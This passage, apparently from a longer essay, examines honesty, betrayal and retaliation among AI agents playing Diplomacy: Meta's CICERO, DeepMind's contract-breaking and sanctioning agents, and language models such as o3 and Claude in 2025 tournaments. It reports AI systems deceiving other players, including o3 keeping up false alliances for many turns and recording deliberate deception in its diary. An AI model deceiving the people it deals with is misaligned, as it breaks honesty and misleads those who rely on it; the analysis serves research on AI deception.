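CICERO could, however, predict that other players would hold grudges. Its predictions used larger values of λ, which gave more weight to human habits, including vengeful ones. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing France, has been fighting England and offers to stop. In one version, England agrees and promises to withdraw. CICERO then predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, pulls back its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. In another, England replies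 that it can't trust France after fighting all game. CICERO then predicts a roughly 90% chance that England will attack, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh.

In a third version, England agrees only if France also gives up its positions in Kiel and Holland. CICERO moves its fleet back but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it to attack. To make peace despite the earlier fighting, CICERO needed only a reply that made English cooperation likely and a plan that remained safe if England was lying. It did not need an apology or compensation.

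Goff saw this as a strength. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him saying that many human players start "getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". He helped build the system, but the planning rule supports his claim.

### Was it honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, another co-author, went further, saying it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. On its website, Meta presented honesty as one of CICERO's tactics.

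CICERO's design tied its messages to its plans. When the language model wrote a message, its input included the orders that CICERO meant to give that turn. The model had learned from human messages, many of which were lies, so Meta could not just label each message with the orders that its sender gave afterwards. If Italy promised peace and then attacked, for example, that label would have trained the model to promise peace when it planned to attack.

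Meta therefore trained a separate model to infer which orders a message announced, and left the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive out of that model's training data. Meta picked those turns by estimating how likely a player was to complain afterwards with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The language model still learned from both honest and dishonest messages, but each was now paired with the orders it appeared to promise.

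Two expert players, both co-authors, judged messages written for 126 positions. They found that 93% of the messages agreed with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% when the language model didn't receive the plan. One filter then checked for remaining contradictions. In a test with only 20 contradictions, it caught about 65%.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of CICERO's games and rejected Meta's description. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Four of their cases support the charge of deception to very different degrees and are best considered separately.

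In one game, CICERO's servers had been down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, CICERO falsely replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply may have made CICERO look more human, but it seems more likely to have come from imitating people than from a plan. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because people often mention such things during games. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem.

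In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take the gains available in Turkey and then stab Austria. This answer is poor evidence of why CICERO attacked, because the language model received only the planned orders, not the reasons for them. Brown and colleagues note that it had little ability to explain complex decisions. The answer does give a sensible reason for a pre-emptive attack, and shows how a human player might justify a stab.

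The other two cases come from a single game in which CICERO, as France, finished with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up. CICERO agreed with England to keep an area between them free of units, then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues rightly count this as a betrayal, but CICERO could have changed its plan after making the agreement.

Park and colleagues' strongest case is harder to explain that way. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, CICERO first proposed to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, and Germany agreed. CICERO then said it would help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO never meant to keep its promise to England, because it had already plotted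 with Germany. They call this premeditated deception.

Within a single turn, CICERO could try to steer another player towards orders that helped its own plan. Before it wrote to England, for example, its planning module considered the orders England might plausibly give and included in the intent the ones that would help CICERO's plan most. The language model then wrote a message to fit them. If CICERO planned an attack, these could be orders that left the target exposed.

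One of the filters worked in the same direction. In sensitive situations, the language model wrote eight candidate messages, and the software estimated how the recipient would respond to each. It then discarded the three that were worst for CICERO's planned orders. Meta introduced this filter to stop CICERO from giving its plans away, but it would also rank a message reassuring England above one warning it of an attack.

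The wording of the promise may also have mattered. An offer to help if somebody invades doesn't specify CICERO's moves for this turn, so the filter for contradictions could easily have missed it. In the fast league games, Meta ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine, and a new message from Germany did not interrupt work on a message to England, so the two conversations could be based on slightly different plans.

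None of this amounts to a scheme lasting several turns, because CICERO considered the effect of its messages only on the current turn's orders. It could not work out that a false friendship now would make England easier to attack next year. Park and colleagues go too far if they mean such a scheme by "planning in advance to build a fake alliance". They also argue from selected messages, which don't show what orders CICERO intended as it wrote each one.

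Meta's claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab is harder to defend. The planning module selected attacks on allies whenever it predicted they would score better. Meta only tried to stop CICERO from writing one thing while planning another. The North Sea exchange suggests that CICERO sometimes did that too, which would make that exchange a deliberate betrayal.

The claim that CICERO was "largely honest" is about how often it was honest, so a few damaging transcripts can't refute it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that Meta aimed for honesty but still classifies CICERO as deceptive, because it defines deception by what a system leads others to accept, not by what its designers wanted. The paper attributes the deception to a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans. Meta can therefore be mostly right about its aims while Park and colleagues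 are mostly right about CICERO's conduct.

### How CICERO compared with people

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how often CICERO broke its word across 24 games. Two to four people played in each game, and CICERO controlled the remaining powers. The games usually lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation before each turn. This time the players knew that some of their opponents were AI. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games.

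As in Peskov and colleagues' study, human players marked the lies they sent and the ones they suspected. CICERO couldn't label its own messages, so the researchers needed a measure that worked for both humans and CICERO. They trained software to extract the moves that a message promised or proposed, then compared these with the orders that followed. Agreeing to move to Sweden and then moving elsewhere counted as a broken commitment.

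To measure persuasion, the researchers also recorded the orders each player planned before the negotiation began. People entered theirs, and the researchers took CICERO's from its intents. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
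| CICERO to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| People to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |

CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other, but these figures are rough. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments that the software had flagged were genuine, and the software had missed more than a quarter of the genuine ones. Not every broken commitment is a lie, and because the software looked only at specific moves, it could not detect false offers of alliance, a common kind of human lie.

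The measure gives some support to the description of CICERO as "largely honest", but people suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In a survey after the games, 45% of responses agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

Incoherent messages may explain some of this distrust. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, said in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) that CICERO repeated things Diplomacy players had said before and that its messages were "not reflective of what it's actually doing". His assessment is much harsher than the 93% agreement found by Meta's experts, but the experts judged single messages, whereas May was describing what CICERO said over a whole game. Players who knew they faced a machine may also have been more ready to suspect it.

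The researchers then tested how much CICERO's messages mattered to its results. They ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers but only three of them could send messages. In 60 games the three wrote normally, in 60 they could send only messages about game moves, and in 60 the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

Restricting the messages made almost no difference. The best condition, which allowed only messages about moves, added an estimated 0.2 centres compared with random messages, well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The result applies only to CICERO playing against itself, since the researchers had not yet tried restricted messages against people.

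Meta's simulations suggest that communication itself mattered. A version of CICERO that sent no messages and ignored those it received scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, while an equally strong player would score 14.3%.

People also lied to CICERO more than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages people sent, but people wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. The marked lies made up about 5% of people's messages to CICERO and 2% of their messages to other people.

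The researchers suggest that people lied to CICERO because they believed it didn't hold grudges, which fits Frank's theory. But CICERO was also winning most of these games, which gave people a reason to mislead it. Some may also have felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

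## What happens when retaliation is programmed into Diplomacy agents?

Unlike CICERO, some Diplomacy agents built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, retaliated against anyone who broke an agreement with them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, programmed this rule into the agents, then measured how well promise-breakers fared over thousands of games. All the players were software, and they negotiated through a fixed protocol instead of in English.

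### Agreements that last one turn

DeepMind started with an agent for no-press Diplomacy, which it had trained to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. One neural network generated plausible orders, and another estimated each power's chance of winning from a position. The agent sampled several sets of orders for itself, simulated what the other players might do at the same time, and chose the set with the best average chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues kept both networks fixed and added the ability to make contracts.

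A contract restricts the orders two powers may give on the coming turn, then expires. In the first of two protocols, the only contract available is peace, under which neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit to do so. In the Trieste example, peace would have allowed Italy's spring move into Tyrolia, which was empty and has no supply centre. In the fall, it would have prohibited both the attack on Trieste and the support for it.

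A peace contract takes effect only if both powers propose it. An agent decides whether to propose one by simulating the coming turn with and without the contract and comparing its own chances of winning.

In the second protocol, a contract specifies every order that both powers will give. Each power may offer one contract to each of the others, then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received. Two powers have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy offer tends to fail because the other side prefers a different partner.

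The agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory, to find balanced deals. For each possible contract, they estimate how much each side's chance of winning would rise compared with no deal, multiply the two gains and prefer the highest product. Suppose Austria has a 12% chance of winning without a deal and Italy has 14%. A contract that raises their chances to 18% and 15% scores 6 × 1 = 6. One that raises them to 15% and 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so Austria offers that one.

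Italy might also have a good offer from France. If that offer would give Italy 16%, Italy would gain one point from the second contract instead of three, and the first contract would leave it worse off. The agents therefore simulate the deals that every pair of powers might make and use the results to update what each power could get elsewhere.

Kramár and colleagues' first agents, called Baseline Negotiators, always kept their contracts. When contracts specified every order, these agents won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't negotiate, and they won up to 56% more often when the only contract was peace.

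### What breaking a contract gains

Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could break their contracts. A Simple Deviator negotiates like a Baseline Negotiator but chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, and compares the best orders that break the contract with the best that respect it. It breaks the contract if doing so gives it even a slightly better chance of winning.

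Simple Deviators clearly outperformed Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. A Conditional Deviator learns from a contract what its partner will do, or at least what its partner won't do. For example, Italy can attack Trieste more safely if it knows that Austria has promised to use its army in Budapest to support Galicia.

Both kinds of deviator negotiate exactly as an honest agent would, so neither deliberately betrays anyone in the sense of planning to break a promise while making it. The Conditional Deviator considers breaking the contract only when it chooses its orders. It lacks CICERO's small preference for orders that fit what it has said.

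An agent that wants to attack can also act honestly by refusing to renew the contract. But refusing might warn its partner, whereas breaking the contract lets the agent attack while its partner is still relying on it.

### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of responding to a broken contract. An agent using the first, called a Binary Negotiator, makes no further contracts with an agent that has broken one with it. This is much like the grim trigger strategy, except that it only stops negotiating and doesn't go out of its way to attack.

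A Sanctioning Agent does try to harm the betrayer. Until someone breaks a contract with it, it chooses orders that maximise its own chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. From then until the end of the game, it maximises

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ⱼ is the betrayer's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about reducing it. With α at zero, the agent doesn't retaliate at all. As α grows without limit, it cares only about making the betrayer lose. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so that the agent values one percentage point off the betrayer's chance as highly as one point added to its own. If several players have betrayed it, it subtracts all their chances.

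Suppose Italy has betrayed Austria, and Austria is a Sanctioning Agent with three options:

| Austria's orders | Austria's chance of winning | Italy's chance of winning | Austria's chance minus Italy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend against Russia | 12% | 24% | −12 |
| Attack Italy with some units | 10% | 17% | −7 |
| Attack Italy with everything | 4% | 15% | −11 |

Before the betrayal, Austria would have defended against Russia. Now it attacks Italy with some of its units, giving up two percentage points to take seven from Italy. It rejects the all-out attack, which would mean giving up six more points to take only two more from Italy. With α at 1, Austria never gives up more than it takes from the betrayer, by its own estimates, but it can still make much larger sacrifices than CICERO would have made.

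Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes beat them, though deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators in the game. Sanctioning Agents did even better, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. When nobody broke a contract, Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents behaved exactly like Baseline Negotiators and kept all the benefits of negotiating.

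These results don't show that punishing benefits the punisher, because a Sanctioning Agent can outperform a deviator and still do worse than if it had left the punishment to others. In the example, Austria and Italy together lose nine points when Austria retaliates, and the other five powers gain them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in public goods games, describes this as a second-order dilemma in which the enforcer bears the losses from punishing, so each player may prefer that someone else do it.

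Kramár and colleagues found that punishing sets an agent back more as more agents break their contracts, and that an agent that could learn might stop punishing or start breaking contracts itself. They describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium, meaning that an agent could still gain something by changing its behaviour. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest that agents might need repeated games against the same opponents, or a system for tracking reputations, to keep cooperation from eroding.

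### When the betrayer adapts

Conditional Deviators did badly against Sanctioning Agents, but the threat of punishment never deterred them from breaking contracts for tiny gains. Their networks were fixed and came from agents that never made contracts, so the Deviators had no way to take the punishment into account. These games measure how much damage punishment does after a betrayal.

To measure deterrence, Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers chose the two thresholds by testing many combinations. For each combination, one Learned Deviator played six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games.

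The measure of the other players' ability to retaliate is the smaller of two numbers: the deviator's strongest contract partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of everyone except that partner and the deviator. The first number is small when the partner is too weak to do much harm. The second is small when the partner is the deviator's only serious rival, and so already has every reason to attack.

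| | Deviator | Strongest partner | Everyone else | Ability to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak partner | 60% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| Two-way race | 55% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Open game | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

When only two players can still win, a vengeful player would choose the same orders as a purely selfish one, so the threat of revenge adds nothing. The betrayer's chance of winning is then one minus the victim's, so *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ in the punishment formula equals 2*V*ᵢ − 1, and the orders that maximise this also maximise *V*ᵢ alone. A grudge matters most when other powers are still in contention, because the victim might otherwise have turned its attention to them.

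With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept almost all its contracts:

| | Peace contracts | Contracts specifying every order |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

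The deviator's advantage is tiny, at 1.7%. If every game had a single winner, the deviator would win about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. Its success in the games where it broke a contract is less impressive than it looks, because it waited until betrayal was safe and was probably already ahead in many of those games. But it considered only two features of the position, so a more sophisticated betrayer might gain more.

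The Learned Deviator kept its promises only because its best-performing thresholds led it to, and it broke its word once retaliation no longer mattered much. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest the game may reward this strategy, so people and software can arrive at it independently.

### Does the rule work like anger?

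Bachrach and Kramár describe the Sanctioning Agent as "an opponent with a grudge". This fits the definition of a grudge given earlier, because the agent's hostility is directed at the player who betrayed it and lasts until the end of the game, even if cooperating with that player would serve it better.

The retaliation is a clearer case of sacrifice than most revenge in human Diplomacy, where a player may accept a loss to teach the others a lesson. A Sanctioning Agent gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone more likely to keep a promise later in that game, because no agent learns during play. Agents respond only to contracts broken with themselves, Conditional Deviators never adjust, and the Learned Deviator's thresholds stay fixed. The Sanctioning Agent retaliates because DeepMind designed it to maximise something different after a betrayal.

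A rule like this can therefore act as a commitment device without emotion. The agent calculates every turn, as CICERO did, but it can't go back to choosing moves only to improve its own chances. The Learned Deviator's record also suggests that the rule deters betrayal, as Frank and Hirshleifer expected anger to do.

People, however, can give some warning that they will retaliate. *Predictably Angry* tested whether strangers can predict who will retaliate in the ultimatum game. The researchers photographed people before telling them about the game, then showed observers pairs of photographs, each with one person who had later rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. The observers picked out the person who had rejected the offer 10% more often than they would have by guessing, so the warning was weak.

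Displays of anger can also make a threat more believable. Reed and DeScioli describe an ultimatum game in which an actress, playing the person who receives the offer, first sent a written demand and a short video. When she demanded 70% of the money, people offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. Her expression made no difference when she demanded half, which people already found believable.

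Sanctioning Agents give no warning that they will retaliate. Until someone betrays them, they behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators, and the protocol has no message for making a threat. A betrayer meeting one for the first time would therefore learn of the punishment only when it happened. According to *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, animals can learn the consequences of ignoring a threat by trial and error or from each other's signals. The Learned Deviator's thresholds came from trial and error on a scale that no human player could match.

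Announcing a retaliation rule would not be enough to convince opponents, because a Baseline Negotiator could make the same announcement and never retaliate. Designers could publish an agent's code and let opponents confirm that the agent is running it. That would be stronger evidence that the agent will retaliate than an angry face, but DeepMind didn't test this approach.

The rule also doesn't allow for forgiveness. Any broken contract triggers the same response, whether it involved a minor incursion or the loss of a home centre, and nothing the betrayer does later can change it. This removes one reason for restraint, since a betrayer that stops attacking gets no better treatment than one that continues. It may also prevent the two sides from making deals that would help them both.

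People, by contrast, weigh the value of the relationship against the risk of more harm, and a betrayer can influence both judgements. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* (Billingsley and Losin, 2017) describes a study of 337 people who had recently been hurt by someone close to them. Apologies and other conciliatory gestures made victims value the relationship more and expect less harm from it, and both changes helped explain why they forgave.

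A Sanctioning Agent could make only part of this judgement. It can estimate what a new contract with the betrayer would be worth, but its formula now counts the betrayer's gain as a loss. It has no estimate of how likely the betrayer is to cheat again, and the betrayer has no way to apologise. Among humans, communication from the punisher to the offender also seems to matter, as *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports that people in a prisoner's dilemma punished less when they could tell the offender how they felt.

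Permanent punishment suits DeepMind's version of the game better than it would suit full-press Diplomacy. DeepMind's contracts define exactly which orders break them, so an agent never punishes a partner over a misunderstanding. In full-press Diplomacy, promises are often vague, so permanent punishment could lead to a war over a mistake.

DeepMind's researchers wrote the punishment rule themselves, and agents might not adopt one on their own. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that AI agents agreed on through deliberation with rules that emerged from an evolutionary process. In 30 runs across three environments, the deliberating agents never proposed that one of them should punish another at a loss to itself. They proposed penalties, but only ones imposed by an overseer or by the simulation itself. The evolutionary process did produce a rule under which agents punished each other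 at a loss to themselves.

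## How have language models behaved in Diplomacy tournaments since 2025?

The language models that have played Diplomacy since 2025 are general-purpose assistants, with no built-in rule for punishing promise-breakers and no planning module like CICERO's. They write their own messages and choose their own orders, so any loyalty or hostility they show comes from their training, their instructions or the state of the game.

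To play Diplomacy, a language model needs software called a harness, which describes the board, delivers the model's messages and turns its answers into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presented a harness that works with almost any language model, including small ones with no special training in the game.

### What a model sees each turn

Each turn, the model receives a long text that lists every unit and supply centre, the orders the model may give, and the orders all seven powers gave in earlier turns. For each of the model's units, the harness also finds the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres to capture. In one example, the text for an Italian army in Venice lists the Austrian fleet next door in Trieste.

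The text also includes the goals and private diary the model wrote earlier, along with the label it gave its relationship with each of the other powers. Duffy and colleagues score the five possible labels as enemy (−2), unfriendly (−1), neutral (0), friendly (1) and ally (2).

A turn then goes as follows:

1. The models negotiate, usually for three rounds. In each round they all write at the same time, either privately or to everyone.
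2. Each model summarises the negotiations for its own later use. It notes which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them, and updates its goals and labels.
3. Each model gives its orders. If an answer is late or invalid, the harness tries again, and if that fails the unit holds.

The 2025 preprint by Duffy and colleagues reproduces the instructions for the second step, which tell the model that it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it must pass on anything important to its "future self". If the model leaves a promise out of its summary, it might therefore not consider that promise when choosing its orders.

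Unlike CICERO, these models keep a running estimate of how far they can trust each player, in the form of a one-word label. They can also write in the diary that Italy took Trieste after promising peace, and a grudge could persist there for many years of play. But the model can change the label every turn, so it is free to relabel an enemy as a friend as soon as it needs one.

The summary also records what a model says it intends to do before it gives its orders. This helps researchers identify deliberate betrayals, though a model's stated intention may not determine its orders. The question could also remind a model that it can break its word.

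The instructions also tell the model to expand aggressively and accept nothing less than 18 centres, which gives it little reason to be content with a smaller share alongside an ally. They state the year the game will end, so a calculating player could plan a betrayal for the last turn.

### France against six weaker opponents

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games that ran until 1925 at the latest. Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral, played the other six powers. They scored each game like this:

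Score = *Y*(alive) + *SC* + *W* × (*Y*(max) − *Y*(win))

- *Y*(alive) is the year in which France was eliminated, or the final year if it survived.
- *SC* is the number of centres France held at that point.
- *W* is 1 if France won and 0 if it didn't.
- *Y*(max) is the final year, and *Y*(win) is the year of the win.

The published scores make sense if years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres then scores 25 + 10 = 35. One that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48, and one eliminated in 1910 scores only 10. The average scores, from Duffy and colleagues' preprint, were:

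| Model | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | Cohere | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
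| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence. Gemma scored lowest, at 29.4, which is what France would score by surviving to the end with four or five centres, after starting with three.

Many of the weaker models ordered their units to hold position more than half the time. The game software also rejected between 6% and 14% of models' orders because of mistakes. If a model promises to support an ally's attack but writes the support order incorrectly, the ally gets no help, just as if the model had betrayed it.

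The benchmark is a good test of whether a model can play Diplomacy, but a poor test of how it treats equally strong opponents. France was a much better position than Russia in CICERO's games, and in this benchmark France's neighbours were all weak players. A model that betrayed them risked less than it would have against stronger players.

### Did friendship hold o3 back?

Other powers usually rate a player lower as its military grows. Of the two leading models, o3 was still rated fairly well when its military was large, while Kimi-K2 was rated much lower. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether good relationships were slowing o3 down by making it less likely to take territory from its allies.

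They tested the idea by running the same benchmark without messages. In these no-press games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.79).

If o3 gave up centres to stay loyal to its allies, that would be evidence of commitment. But Kimi-K2 was good at threatening weak neighbours, so it might have gained from being able to talk, which would narrow the gap even if o3 showed no loyalty. The narrowing could also be chance, because the two leads differ by about two and a half points, less than the margin of error on either model's full-press score. A better test would be to look for turns on which o3 could safely have taken an ally's centre and didn't.

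The models' ratings of one another suggest that their hostility came from calculation rather than grudges. As a model gained centres, it increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, while Duffy and colleagues report that the others' opinions of it stayed more neutral. If past injuries were driving the hostility, the powers that lost territory should have become the more hostile side. A model that needs its neighbours' centres, however, has good reason to treat them as enemies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the exception, as its ratings of other powers did not fall as steeply.

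Two models can also rate the same relationship differently. In over 40% of its relationships, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it. Llama 4 Maverick rated the other power higher than it was rated about as often. A model that rates its neighbour as an ally when the neighbour rates it as only friendly may rely on help it doesn't get.

### Kimi-K2 as bully and as victim

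Duffy and colleagues' preprint describes two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. In the first, it played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In fall 1906 it told Italy to pull back two armies or face a full invasion, and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps if Italy complied. Italy did everything Kimi-K2 asked, including accepting a French army in Tuscany. In spring 1908 Kimi-K2 used that army to invade. It wrote in its diary that moving on Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion, and made no complaint about Italy in the entry.

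In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and was under attack from o3, which played Russia. In fall 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have kept defending itself. o3 took Constantinople and then advanced on Ankara, and Kimi-K2 kept asking for cooperation as its position collapsed.

By fall 1905 Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, had effectively lost. o3 suggested that it disband its last fleet and promised in return that nobody would pester it "in any future games", though the harness carries nothing over from one game to the next. Kimi-K2 accepted, asked o3 to keep its word and passed on intelligence about Italy as a parting gift.

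This is close to the last-round case, where retaliation can no longer benefit the player who retaliates. A vengeful Turkey would have used its last fleet to obstruct Russia, while a purely calculating one would have had no reason to obstruct or help Russia. Kimi-K2's choice to help Russia looks more like an assistant's habit of being helpful than like anger or calculation.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones, but the two games can't establish this because Kimi-K2 was winning in the first and under attack in the second. It may have been responding to its position on the board. Separating the two explanations would require replaying the same position with a different opponent.

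### The 2025 tournament

Alex Duffy, the paper's first author, launched the project in June 2025 at Every, a technology publication. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 competing models, with seven playing in each game. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Spectators could watch the games online.

o3 won most often, and according to Every it did so by deceiving the others. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) describes a game in which o3, playing Italy, told different players different stories for more than 40 game years. It assured Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while it secretly arranged Germany's downfall.

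In another episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed about to win as Germany, and o3 led a coalition to stop it. Meanwhile, o3 quietly protected Germany from elimination, then changed course and won the game itself. Protecting a weakened Germany made strategic sense because it would have kept o3's rivals busy.

o3's diary provides the best evidence that some of this was deliberate. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports, from Duffy's account, that o3 noted in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". CICERO could not have planned such a thing, because it considered the effect of its messages only on the current turn. If Every's descriptions are accurate, o3 kept up false friendships for dozens of turns.

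o3 also betrayed Claude, which began one game as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 persuaded Claude to change sides by offering a four-way draw, then eliminated it and won. Every's summary of the rules mentions a win at 18 centres but doesn't mention draws. Every says the Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, which may be why the offer appealed to Claude.

That preference is the tournament's best candidate for an emotional commitment, because a purely calculating player wouldn't keep the peace when doing so was making it lose. But the claim that defeat was certain is Every's judgement. Claude may have believed that cooperation was still its best chance, in which case it was calculating, but badly. Records of its diary and its other options on those turns would help to settle this.

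DeepSeek's R1 was the most openly aggressive model. It began one game with an unprovoked threat, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight". This threat faced Schelling's problem, because it could help R1 only if the other player believed R1 would carry it out. Every also reports that R1's personality changed with the country it played, which suggests that it was acting a part. Opponents can't learn to fear R1's aggression if it disappears when R1 plays a different country.

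Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word messages and was soon eliminated. Firstpost reports that Llama 4 Maverick was surprisingly good at winning allies and planning betrayals.

The organiser chose these episodes because they were entertaining, so they can't show how often any model lied. The number of games is also unclear, as Firstpost reports 15 runs while Every's newsletter reports dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours. Much of Duffy's article is behind a paywall, and Firstpost's retelling of it misnames o3 as "ChatGPT 3.0".

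### A closer look at one game

The project's records of individual games provide a check on some of this. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025) is an automated report on a May 2025 game that o3 won as Germany. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Italy in that game and did not behave like a pacifist.

Italy repeatedly assured Austria that their pact still held, but in spring 1902 it moved its army from Venice to Trieste and took the centre. In fall 1908 it promised several times that its army in Rumania would support a German attack on Warsaw, then ordered that army to hold, and the attack failed. A year later it made the same promise and broke it in the same way, this time while talking to Turkey about acting against Germany.

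In one game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice broke explicit promises to the same partner. This is evidence against describing all the Claude models of 2025 as too cooperative to betray anyone. However, one game can't refute a general tendency towards peace, and the newer Claude Opus 4 may behave differently.

o3's response to the first broken promise is just as interesting. It planned the same attack a year later and again counted on Italian help. An agent with a grudge would hardly have done that, and a careful calculator should at least have doubted the offer. Perhaps o3 simply had no better way to take Warsaw.

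Three years later Germany betrayed Italy in turn. In spring 1912 o3 promised Italy and Russia that it would withdraw its army from Galicia to Silesia, and asked Italy to keep its units still as proof of sincerity. The army captured Budapest instead. Ordinary expansion explains this at least as well as revenge for Warsaw, because Budapest was a supply centre and the move also broke the promise to Russia.

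In fall 1914 o3 betrayed Russia again. It promised to support a Russian army's move from Warsaw to Ukraine, then sent its own army into Warsaw.

The automated report lists 84 betrayals, 101 collaborations and 43 cases of playing both sides in this game. I would not put much weight on the betrayal count, since the evidence for one of the highest-scoring betrayals is a reference to an "erstwhile Habsburg ally", with no quoted promise.

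### How models' messages differ from people's

Human players build trust partly through small talk, jokes and apologies. Li and colleagues linked apologies and rapport to gains in supply centres in human games, and also tested whether language models negotiate the same way.

Researchers took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and had a model stand in for one of the players. The model received the board, the recent orders and the conversation so far, and replied to the other player's last message. They tested three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Magistral.

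A judging model then marked which of eight tactics each reply contained:

- discussing moves
- sharing information about other players
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologising
- paying compliments
- expressing personal thoughts
- reassuring the other player about their position

Li and colleagues divided each mark by the number of sentences, so an apology in a four-sentence message counted as 0.25. Averaging over all the phases gave each model a profile of eight numbers, **m**, which they compared with the human profile, **h**. One of their measures was the ordinary distance between the two:

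distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₈ − *h*₈)²]

Magistral came closest to the human profile. The model trained on R1's reasoning differed most, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three fell short on personal thoughts and reassurance.

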